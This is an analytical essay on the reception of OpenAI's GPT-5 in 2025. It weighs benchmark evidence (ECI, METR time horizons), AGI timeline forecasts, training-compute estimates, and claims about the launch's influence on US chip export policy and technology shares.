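These shares are approximate. Kwa and colleagues give o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, which would reduce GPT-5's share to 7%. Using METR's revised estimates, it would be 14%. The error ranges for o3 and GPT-5 on the ECI overlap. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses for the ECI, give capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5, which makes GPT-5's share 13%. They suggest using the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit for judging other models. By that measure, o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, was already half a unit better than GPT-4.

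FrontierMath is an exception. On these research-level mathematics problems, o3 was barely better than o1, and GPT-5 scored two and a half times as high as o3. OpenAI's launch figures show a smaller but still large gap. In Epoch AI's tests, o4-mini, released in April 2025, had scored up to 19%, so some of this gain was available earlier to anyone who knew that the smaller model was better at these problems. Even so, the claim that everything had already arrived with o3 is too strong, because much of the improvement on the hardest mathematics was new, although very few users had a reason to notice it.

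### How far to trust a single scale

The ECI partly addresses the complaint about hand-picked benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted their original statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They did not include release dates or training compute, yet the estimates of capability still rose roughly linearly over time. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, whether or not the results are favorable, so developers can't raise a model's score just by publishing only flattering results.

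A single score hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to do better than predicted on programming and worse on a test that uses images, while some of Google's showed the reverse. Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks. The index does not score models from before 2023, so it cannot be used to compare GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 with GPT-5's over GPT-4. The time horizon is the best available evidence for that comparison.

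The time horizon covers a narrower range of tasks, mostly software work, at which AI companies have tried especially hard to improve their models. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the absolute horizons differ greatly. Doublings may also represent different amounts of progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found them harder to achieve on longer tasks. If that also holds as horizons grow from seconds to minutes, GPT-5's 4.6 doublings represent more progress than the same number would have earlier.

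### Progress at each price and speed

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher, offered a related explanation for the disagreement. He argued that AI had kept improving steadily at every level of price, speed and public access, but that the pace looked very different depending on which models people followed. It looked faster for reasoning models than for models that answer immediately, and faster still for expensive Pro versions and for models that companies used only internally.

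How much users gained from GPT-5 depended on which OpenAI model they had used before. For a subscriber who always used the best reasoning model, the ECI rose by 2.9 points between April and August 2025. Someone who had used the cheap GPT-4o mini since July 2024 and then moved to GPT-5 mini gained 19 points, from 126.9 to 145.8 by Epoch AI's figures. Someone who moved to GPT-5 mini from o4-mini gained nothing, because o4-mini had already reached 146.5 in April 2025. These three users could each describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether OpenAI's models were improving quickly.

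Falling prices made some progress even harder to see, because comparisons of top scores don't show when the same work becomes cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Comparisons of released models also missed progress in more expensive ones. Shortly before the launch, an unreleased OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

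### If OpenAI had used the name earlier

In Lovely's view, OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to the o3 preview, the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which "probably would have seemed more worthy of the name". Others have said that even o1 would have qualified. By the full release of o1, 21 months after GPT-4, OpenAI had made 70% of the eventual gain on the ECI. By the release of o3, 25 months after GPT-4, it had made 88%. If o3 had been called GPT-5, the August 2025 model would probably have been called something like GPT-5.1, and few people would have judged the whole field by it.

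But releasing o3 as GPT-5 would have been awkward. The public could not use the December preview, and most of its gains were reportedly lost when OpenAI turned it into a product. The released version was slow and unusually prone to stating falsehoods, so launching it as GPT-5 might have drawn complaints too.

People who followed only the GPT numbers saw a different sequence. On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The two steps are almost equal, which fits Mark Chen's description of GPT-4.5 as half a step. But o1, which came out before GPT-4.5, scored five points higher. By then, people could no longer tell from a model's number how good it was compared with OpenAI's other models.

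### Thresholds of usefulness

Even if the two steps were equally large on every scale, the first might still have mattered more. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and most people had no use for it. GPT-4 was useful enough for companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley to build it into their products. Models can go from useless to useful at a given task only once. Lovely accepted this, writing that some improvements open up entire new frontiers while others are incremental, and that less new ground remains as models get better.

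But his account of GPT-3 also weakens the contrast. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions by 2021, and it improved on that version with InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 came out. Earlier releases had therefore already crossed the most important threshold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Crossing it seems like part of GPT-4's leap because few people outside the field had used the models in between.

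The models before GPT-5 had also brought new abilities, one at a time. Lovely asked readers to imagine how people in March 2023 would have reacted to a GPT-4 that could search the internet, write and run code, generate images and hold a spoken conversation. ChatGPT had gained all of these abilities before August 2025, and its users had got used to each one before the next appeared. An AI commentator who posts as Simeon suggested that each GPT generation had been a smaller jump in capability than the last but a bigger jump in usefulness. He reasoned that most practical uses fail because of rare errors, so a modest gain in reliability can make many of them workable at once.

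Simeon offered this as a theory, and it is difficult to test because benchmarks don't record when a tool becomes good enough for someone to rely on. METR's studies of code that passes its tests but still needs repair show how far scores can diverge from usefulness. Newport and others remembered GPT-4 as the more transformative release, and they may well have been right about their own work. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly to write emails had most of what they needed in 2023. The later gains were largest in mathematics and programming, and Lovely admitted that people outside those fields could barely see them.

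### People who had never used a reasoning model

The argument that the gains had already arrived works best for people who had been using the earlier releases, but most users had not. Before the launch, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model, so almost none of them had seen the gains from o1 and o3. If GPT-5 had given these people a reasoning model for every question, they would have received most of two years' progress in one day. Wildeford made a similar point in the subtitle of his review, "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

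Most of them did not see the leap, because the router still sent most of their questions to gpt-5-main. If they found the release unimpressive, it was because they were comparing one fast model with another, not because they had already been using o3.

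## The view that GPT-5 was on trend and ruled out very fast progress

Some people judged GPT-5 against predictions based on earlier models rather than against their memories of GPT-4. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI, had predicted that METR would measure a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% chance that the figure would fall between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The day after the launch, Wildeford wrote that GPT-5 was "very on-trend" and should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033.

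Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, came to similar conclusions. All three thought that AI was still improving quickly, and that GPT-5's modest improvement was evidence against a sudden acceleration.

### What a result on trend can show

Wildeford's forecast was right, but his interval was wide. Its lower bound was 84 minutes, and METR had estimated o3 at 92, so the forecast would have been right even if GPT-5 had only matched o3.

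Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the result should change someone's mind:

P(H | result) ∝ P(H) × P(result | H)

H is a hypothesis about the pace of progress, and P(result | H) is the chance of METR's measurement if H is true. Suppose someone considered three hypotheses equally likely before the launch. The size of the measurement error comes from treating METR's range of 1 to 4.5 hours as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale.

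| Hypothesis | GPT-5's true horizon | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stopped at o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 33% | 41% |
| Progress followed Wildeford's trend | 2 hours 54 minutes | 33% | 58% |
| Progress suddenly accelerated | 8 hours | 33% | under 1% |

The result nearly rules out the acceleration hypothesis. It favours the trend over a recent stall by a factor of only 1.4, and the probability of a stall rises slightly because acceleration has become so much less likely. This comparison slightly understates the support for the trend, because GPT-5's lead over o3 is more certain than either model's figure alone.

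A stall that began soon after GPT-4 is much easier to reject, because measurement error could not explain the 25-fold growth in the horizon since then. Greenblatt drew this conclusion from the results of 2025 as a whole, and it counts against Newport and Marcus, who were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4. But growth can look exponential until it levels off, and Greenblatt accepted that the trend might be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

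One of Wildeford's readers questioned whether he should have kept his 2033 date, arguing that a result on trend narrows the range of possible dates without changing the mean, so the median, which is usually earlier than the mean, should move later. But the mean doesn't have to stay fixed. Suppose AGI were ten doublings away, and each doubling took 4, 7 or 20 months with equal probability. The median wait would be 70 months and the mean 103. If new evidence raised the chance of the middle pace to 60% and cut the other two to 20% each, the median would still be 70 months, but the mean would fall to 90. Wildeford could therefore keep his date and become more confident in it.

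### Greenblatt's revised forecast

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies might rapidly scale up reinforcement learning and get large training runs to work well. He thought this could plausibly have produced a time horizon of 8 hours by August.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, but without any very large jumps. He gave these doubling times for METR's measure:

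- Historical average: about 210 days, or 3.3-fold growth a year
- 2024: about 185 days, or 3.9-fold growth a year
- 2025 up to GPT-5: about 135 days, or 6.5-fold growth a year

That summer, METR also reported that progress might recently have been faster than the long-term trend. Greenblatt suspected that much of the speed-up was a one-time bump from o3. METR's original figures fit that explanation, since the increase from o3's 92 minutes to GPT-5's 137 in 113 days implies a doubling time of about 197 days. But with the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give for o3, the doubling time would be almost a year. The two models were released too close together for this comparison to show whether Greenblatt was right.

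Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the easiest doublings lie between 2 and 30 minutes. OpenAI's models passed through most of that range in 2024, so the faster doublings of 2025 were harder to achieve, which also makes the speed-up look more impressive.

Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years or so. At that pace, they would grow from GPT-5's 137 minutes to two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028, after 5.1 doublings. He was more interested in when models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, because he thought automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was only 26 minutes. Reaching a working month would take about 8.6 more doublings, or four years at his expected pace.

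This made it hard to see how AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance that models would reach the month-long mark by the start of 2028, since the horizon would have to double every 96 days. He guessed that automating research engineering would take about two years after that, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Faster progress could shorten these periods, but probably not by enough. He cut his estimate of the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

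Greenblatt's estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Over eight years, a steady trend might be enough, and the results of 2025 had made him more confident that a fairly fast trend would continue. He still lowered the figure because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was plausible, and it had not happened. In *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, Mowshowitz agreed with Greenblatt that precise dates for AGI make little practical difference, but thought that big changes in the chance of upheaval within a few years could matter a lot.

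Greenblatt's forecast also depended on whether doublings would get easier as tasks got longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, gave about a 35% chance that this would at least halve the average doubling time before models could do month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. The argument for Kokotajlo's position is that someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* disputes this, because a two-month project may call for a different approach, such as spending the first weeks on prototypes. GPT-5 provided no evidence either way, since it was far from being able to do tasks of that length.

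### Why reinforcement learning had not produced a leap

Wildeford made a stronger claim than Greenblatt. The o3 preview in December 2024 had led some people to expect that reinforcement learning would make reasoning models improve extremely fast in 2025. Wildeford argued that GPT-5 "should have leapt" if they were right, and that its failure to do so ruled out such rapid progress.

But his argument only works if OpenAI had greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning for GPT-5, and outsiders did not know whether it had. If it had not, the lack of a leap is weak evidence about what such an increase would achieve.

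Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, later gave a separate reason to doubt that reinforcement learning could produce a leap. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on one benchmark from about 26% to 88% had taken 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That is about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase, which is a useful gain, but each further gain takes far more training than the last.

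People who still expected a leap told Greenblatt that companies had been training their models on poor environments (the practice tasks that a model attempts and is scored on), and that progress would jump once companies had good ones. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt agreed that environments would get better, but thought that such improvements had already been driving the trend. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems huge to the people working on it. Progress would slow down if the advances stopped, so another one is no reason to expect an acceleration.

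He applied similar reasoning to the idea that companies had been botching their training runs and would soon get them right. Companies are always moving to larger scales and unfamiliar computing clusters, so they will probably always make mistakes. Even if fixing the mistakes were worth four times as much computing power, he estimated, the gain would be only about half a year of normal progress.

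This argument's weak point is that some advances break trends. Greenblatt counted perhaps two in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pretraining, beginning with GPT-1. If such breakthroughs arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in any three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Greenblatt was also open to rates from one every seven years to one every 20 years, which would make the chance 35% to 14%. A breakthrough might not be enough to automate AI research, but these odds are too high to say that GPT-5 ruled out very fast progress in the years ahead.

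Greenblatt later moved back towards shorter forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he almost doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, to a little under 30%.

### Price and product

In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, written on launch day, Lambert argued that OpenAI needed GPT-5 to live up to the talk of AGI that helped the company raise money, but also to be cheap enough to run for ChatGPT's enormous audience. He thought these goals were incompatible and that OpenAI had chosen to serve the audience. He wrote that raw performance would matter most if AGI were the real goal, but that GPT-5 showed AI was on a more ordinary technological path, where price and product mattered too.

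He considered GPT-5 a solid step along the trend in raw performance. He expected benchmark scores to rise a bit more slowly, but saw no clear barriers to progress for the next 6 to 18 months. He expected products to improve faster than the models' abilities, because companies had not yet used much of what existing models could do. But he now found arguments for an exponential takeoff in ability "very strained".

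Lambert based part of his case on price. GPT-5 cost developers less than Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet, and he took falling prices as a sign that companies could not simply "brute-force scale" their way to much stronger systems. GPT-4.5, which was large, expensive and unpopular, is evidence for his view. But OpenAI was short of chips, so it had good reason to sell a cheap model even if it knew how to build a far better one.

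### Whether a cheap product was a fair test

A reader of Greenblatt's post on the Redwood Research blog objected that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model that could do so, undercut Anthropic on price, and avoid alarming the public while it worked on something better. In that case, GPT-5's time horizon would be a lower bound on what OpenAI could achieve. This objection applies most strongly to Wildeford, who inferred from one product that a whole training method could not bring rapid gains.

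OpenAI did have a better model, at least in mathematics. Before the launch, Altman said that the model behind its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad used new research techniques, and that OpenAI didn't plan to release a model that good at mathematics "for many months". Another reader quoted this on the Redwood Research blog and concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models.

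Greenblatt replied to the first reader that his update did not come mostly from GPT-5. He had used the release as an occasion to write up what he had learned that year, and he conceded that a title such as "my timeline updates from 2025 as of GPT-5" might have been more accurate. A few weeks before the launch, he had predicted a horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes for GPT-5, so the result can't have surprised him much. By then he had also seen releases from Anthropic and xAI, neither of which had achieved a leap by scaling up reinforcement learning.

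This is a good answer to the charge that one unusually cheap model had misled Greenblatt. Several companies with different customers and budgets were competing, and any of them would have gained a great deal from releasing a model with an 8-hour horizon. It is a less complete answer about unreleased models, since the other evidence from 2025 also came mainly from products. Greenblatt guessed that the advance behind the olympiad model was real but worth less than a quarter of a year's progress on software tasks, partly because Google DeepMind had done about as well at the olympiad, probably without the same technique.

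Unreleased models also distort a trend less than they distort a single measurement. If companies always release their models about six months after building them, every point on the graph is about six months late, but the doubling time is still correct. An acceleration could stay hidden only if the delay were growing.

Other readers worried more about the graph itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, one called METR's horizons the best data available for extrapolation but warned that they were a single data set, which might not mean what people thought. METR had found a reason for caution that summer in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Greenblatt's forecasts allowed for some of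 this by assuming a long delay between AI succeeding at month-long benchmark tasks and automating real research. He had guessed the length of that delay and could not check it against GPT-5's result.

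## How the slowdown story was used in Washington and on the markets

Greenblatt responded to GPT-5 and the other releases of 2025 by lowering his odds of very fast progress by ten percentage points. Some people close to American policy drew much stronger conclusions. On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

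### Sacks's post

Sacks used "doomers" to mean people who had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five major American companies competing and none in control. He expected open models to offer 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself" because people would still have to set the goals and check the output.

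The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the whole post approvingly in *David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). Sacks wrote that quality, usability and value for money were all improving strongly, and that the race was dynamic enough for the situation to change. He didn't mention GPT-5 by name. Cowen was "quite pleased with GPT-5", but thought the model counted against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

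Sacks was right that companies could not keep overtaking one another if one of them had already achieved a rapid takeoff, but the close race only rules out a takeoff that had begun by August 2025. People who worry about a takeoff usually expect it to start when AI can do most AI research by itself, and Greenblatt had put that years away even before GPT-5. Until then, one would expect a close race whether or not a takeoff is coming, so the close race of 2025 is weak evidence about later years.

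### What people in Washington were said to believe

Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further than Sacks. He wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was fascinated by how widely the question "what is gonna happen now that GPT-5 is a failure" had spread in Washington. Within a week, many people who barely used AI had asked him this because he was their friend who worked on AI policy. Kasten didn't think the model was a failure. Mowshowitz quoted him and concluded that Washington was "rapidly deciding" that GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry. Mowshowitz suspected that officials who saw the AI race as a contest for market share were pushing this idea because it suited them.

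This is weak evidence of what the whole government believed. Kasten was reporting his own conversations, and both men already feared that officials would take AI too lightly. Krishnan's statement is better evidence, but it shows only what one official thought.

In their *Financial Times* article on whether AI was hitting a wall, Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to affect American trade and technology policy. Their named source, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said the administration wanted to help other countries adopt American AI, a significant departure from earlier policy. He thought this was probably because officials had changed their view of how likely a "hard", or sudden, takeoff was.

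McBride was inferring officials' beliefs from their policy, which predated GPT-5. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the administration announced in May that it was rescinding a Biden-era rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July promoted the export of American hardware, models and software to allied countries. Officials may well have doubted that a takeoff was likely, but if so, they already doubted it before August.

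### The decision on Nvidia's H20 chip

The most specific claim about GPT-5's influence concerns the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier American export limits. It is much less powerful than Nvidia's best chips for training models but still very good at running them. Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that Trump struck a deal to restart H20 sales to China "soon after" Sacks's post. Lovely, in Obsolete, also wrote that Trump's decision came "shortly thereafter", and cited it as an example of the slowdown story's real consequences.

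But Trump had already reversed the policy. In April the government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). On 14 July, 24 days before OpenAI released GPT-5, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences and that it hoped to start deliveries soon.

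| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April | The government tells Nvidia that H20 sales to China need a licence |
| 14 July | Nvidia announces that it will get licences |
| 27 July | Democrats on a House committee object to the reversal |
| Late July | The government begins reviewing licences |
| 6 August | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meets Trump |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
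| 8 August | The Commerce Department starts issuing licences |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
| 10 August | The *Financial Times* reports that the government will take 15% of the revenue |
| 27 August | Nvidia says it has shipped no H20s under the new licences |

US officials at the time linked the reversal to trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it part of an agreement reached in talks with China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to GDN Online, referring to the deal under which China resumed shipments of rare earths. China's commerce ministry disputed this, saying that Washington made the H20 decision by itself after the two countries had already carried out their agreement, according to Pekingnology's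 *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. The *Financial Times*, cited by Reuters, reported that Trump changed his mind after Huang lobbied him in person.

Bessent had also argued that Huawei and other Chinese companies already made an equivalent chip. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quoted this in their letter of 27 July and asked why, after three months, the government was removing a control it had justified on national security grounds. These people disagreed about why the policy had changed, but Trump had made the decision before anyone outside OpenAI and its testers could use GPT-5.

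The licences came one day after the launch, but that timing is weak evidence of a link because the meeting on 6 August preceded both. Reuters' *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says* (2025) reported the meeting, citing two sources. Nvidia had been waiting about three weeks for the paperwork and was frustrated by the delay. According to press reports summarised by DW, Huang agreed to the 15% payment at the White House that week. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw the arrangement as a one-off that came out of Trump's trade negotiations with China.

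Mowshowitz made the same point about timing: "Causation doesn't run backwards in time." He added that GPT-5 had played no part in the administration's deal with the United Arab Emirates or in Sacks's talk of market share, which dated from when he joined the government. He thought that these officials were "already determined to go down this path" and that the botched launch was only their latest talking point.

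The dates support him on the H20. They don't settle whether the talking point made later decisions easier to defend, which was Mowshowitz's worry about the months ahead. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that Trump was now willing to consider selling China a modified version of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). That decision came four months after GPT-5's launch, so the model's reception could have influenced it, but the timing alone is no reason to think it did.

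The H20 licences had little effect that summer. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress blamed "geopolitical issues" and left Chinese H20 sales out of the next quarter's forecast. By then, Chinese officials had raised security concerns about the chip.

### Technology shares in August

Investors hardly reacted to the launch. Mowshowitz compared this with January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. He thought investors had overreacted to R1 and were right not to react much to GPT-5. In mid-August, Heikkilä and colleagues found "little anxiety" among Silicon Valley investors. Nvidia's market value had risen by about a quarter in three months, to $4.4 trillion. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, had gained more than 50% in one month.

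These prices are weaker evidence about AI progress than they might seem. ChatGPT's growth attracted the investors in the article more than the prospect of AGI did, and several believed that businesses had barely begun to use the models they already had. An investor with those views could have accepted that progress was slowing and still kept their shares.

The mood changed the following week. At his dinner with reporters, Altman had compared the enthusiasm for AI to the dotcom bubble. "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth," he said, in remarks Fortune quoted from The Verge. He called the valuations of some three-person start-ups "insane". Then a report from the Nanda Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to circulate. It found that 95% of the organisations it covered were getting no return from generative AI.

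On Tuesday 19 August the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.4%, its biggest drop in three weeks. Fortune reported that Nvidia fell 3.5%, Oracle 5.9% and the data company Palantir 9.4%. The selling was concentrated in AI and other technology companies, but nearly 70% of S&P 500 companies rose that day, according to UBS's *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*. The next morning the Nasdaq fell more than 1.2% further, as Nolan (2025) reported in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*.

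Nolan and UBS linked the fall to the MIT report and Altman's warning. An Associated Press story in Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* describes the report as one possible cause but suggests that high share prices may have mattered more. Nvidia had gained 35.5% since January, and Palantir had more than doubled. None of these accounts lists GPT-5 as a main cause.

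The timing also makes a direct link unlikely. The sell-off came on the eighth trading day after the launch, and traders usually act sooner on news that everyone has seen. Disappointment with the launch may have made them readier to believe a gloomy report, though this is hard to check. The MIT finding was about what companies had earned from their AI projects so far, not the pace of AI progress, and a company can fail to profit from a model that is improving quickly.

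The sharpest selling lasted about two days, and Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss during the second. On 27 August the company reported that its data-centre revenue had grown 56% in a year, and it forecast record sales for the next quarter. Shares fell again on 29 August, but the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, finished the month only 0.16% lower by Fortune's figures. The worry lasted longer than the fall in prices, and Fortune described constant talk throughout the month about whether AI was a bubble.

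### Whether gradual release had backfired

Lovely saw a deeper problem in the reaction to GPT-5, which was far more capable than GPT-4 yet made people less concerned. Altman has long defended iterative deployment, the policy of releasing steadily better models so that society has time to notice and respond. Lovely thought this might be Altman's only surviving safety plan. It had seemed to work in 2023. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn that advanced AI could threaten human existence, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models.

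He concluded that iterative deployment, the gradual release of models meant to warn society about AI progress, "may be intrinsically flawed" as a safety strategy. In his view, it had led people to ignore progress, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out so close together that people expected shocks and dismissed smaller advances.

Lovely also applied the argument to dangerous abilities. Shortly before GPT-5, OpenAI had released models whose weights anyone can download. This makes their safety features easy to remove, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI judged that the models might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with similar models already available. If each new model is allowed to add a small risk of up to ε to what is already public, n releases can add as much as nε, even though every model passed the test.

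The best answer to the first argument is that a company could release models gradually and still avoid the problems Lovely blamed, which were OpenAI's confusing names, Altman's exaggerations and the launch errors. Releasing nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also looks worse. The public would have seen more than two years of progress in one day, which would have caused more alarm but left people no time to adapt and outside researchers no models in between to test. METR could show that time horizons were doubling every few months because companies kept releasing models.

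This answer works only if someone adds up the small steps and officials pay attention to the total. Kasten's acquaintances, who barely used AI and had heard that GPT-5 was a failure, were not paying attention to it. The answer also doesn't address the argument about dangerous abilities. Addressing that would require a developer to test each model against a fixed limit as well as against its predecessors.

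The evidence that gradual release misled the government is weaker, because Sacks held his views before GPT-5 and kept them afterwards. In August 2025 he argued that the doomers' forecasts were wrong. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose its lead. This new argument did not depend on AI progress being slow. Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race.

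## Was GPT-5 a test of scaling?

Unless OpenAI had scaled something up to build GPT-5, Marcus could not treat the model as proof that scaling had failed. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, scaling had mainly meant a much larger pretraining run. OpenAI has never published GPT-5's training compute, but outside estimates put it far below what people would expect from the name. Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 support those estimates.

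### How much compute went into GPT-5

The compute of a pretraining run is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. When a developer publishes neither, Epoch AI tries to work from the number of chips and the length of the run. If those are unknown too, it works backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use that method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they think.

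Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-5's training compute from indirect signs of the model's size, such as its price and speed. Its median estimate was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thought the total was probably under 10^26. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 80 trillion tokens, for example, would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders don't know either number for GPT-5, and doubling either one would double the compute.

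The table compares this with the other GPT models. OpenAI published the GPT-3 figure, and the GPT-2 figure follows from Transformer's comparison of that model with a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The rest are based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 10^21 | 1/20,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/70 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
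| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.6–5.7 × 10^26 | 3–27 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 5 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, had the pattern continued | 1–2 × 10^27 | 50–100 |

The range for GPT-4.5 is wide because two methods give different estimates. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used evidence including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona to estimate that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the run used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI now favours a figure above 10^26, so GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less compute than the one before it.

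The estimate for GPT-5 could be too low. A developer can keep a model small so that it is cheap to run, but train it on far more text than its size would normally justify. Suppose OpenAI had trained 250 billion active parameters on about 310 trillion tokens. That would take roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 175 million H100-hours. If reinforcement learning took as many hours again, the total would be 350 million, costing $700 million to $1 billion at $2–3 an hour. A run on that much text is unlikely, but a company could plausibly manage it by repeating each document up to five times. A small model can therefore be expensive to train, but most of the extra money would have gone into making it cheaper to run, and even this version would have fallen short of 10^27 FLOP.

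If Epoch AI's estimate is right, scaling laws gave no reason to expect a leap from GPT-5's pretraining. With the earlier example exponent of −0.05, using 2.4 times the compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 4%, while using 100 times the compute reduces it by 21%.

### Why OpenAI would train a smaller model

Epoch AI's explanation starts with how reasoning models changed the relative cost of pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve equal performance with a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

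The numbers are only illustrative. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had actually cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. Its estimate of a tenfold saving was based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

The same example shows why OpenAI would want to put additional money into post-training. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for pretraining.

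This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which it had already pretrained. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. A larger model needs more time and compute for each practice task in reinforcement learning. Researchers need many trial runs to find settings that work, so every experiment on a large model delays the next one. They also need good practice tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI could finish a smaller model sooner, which mattered because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at programming and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023.

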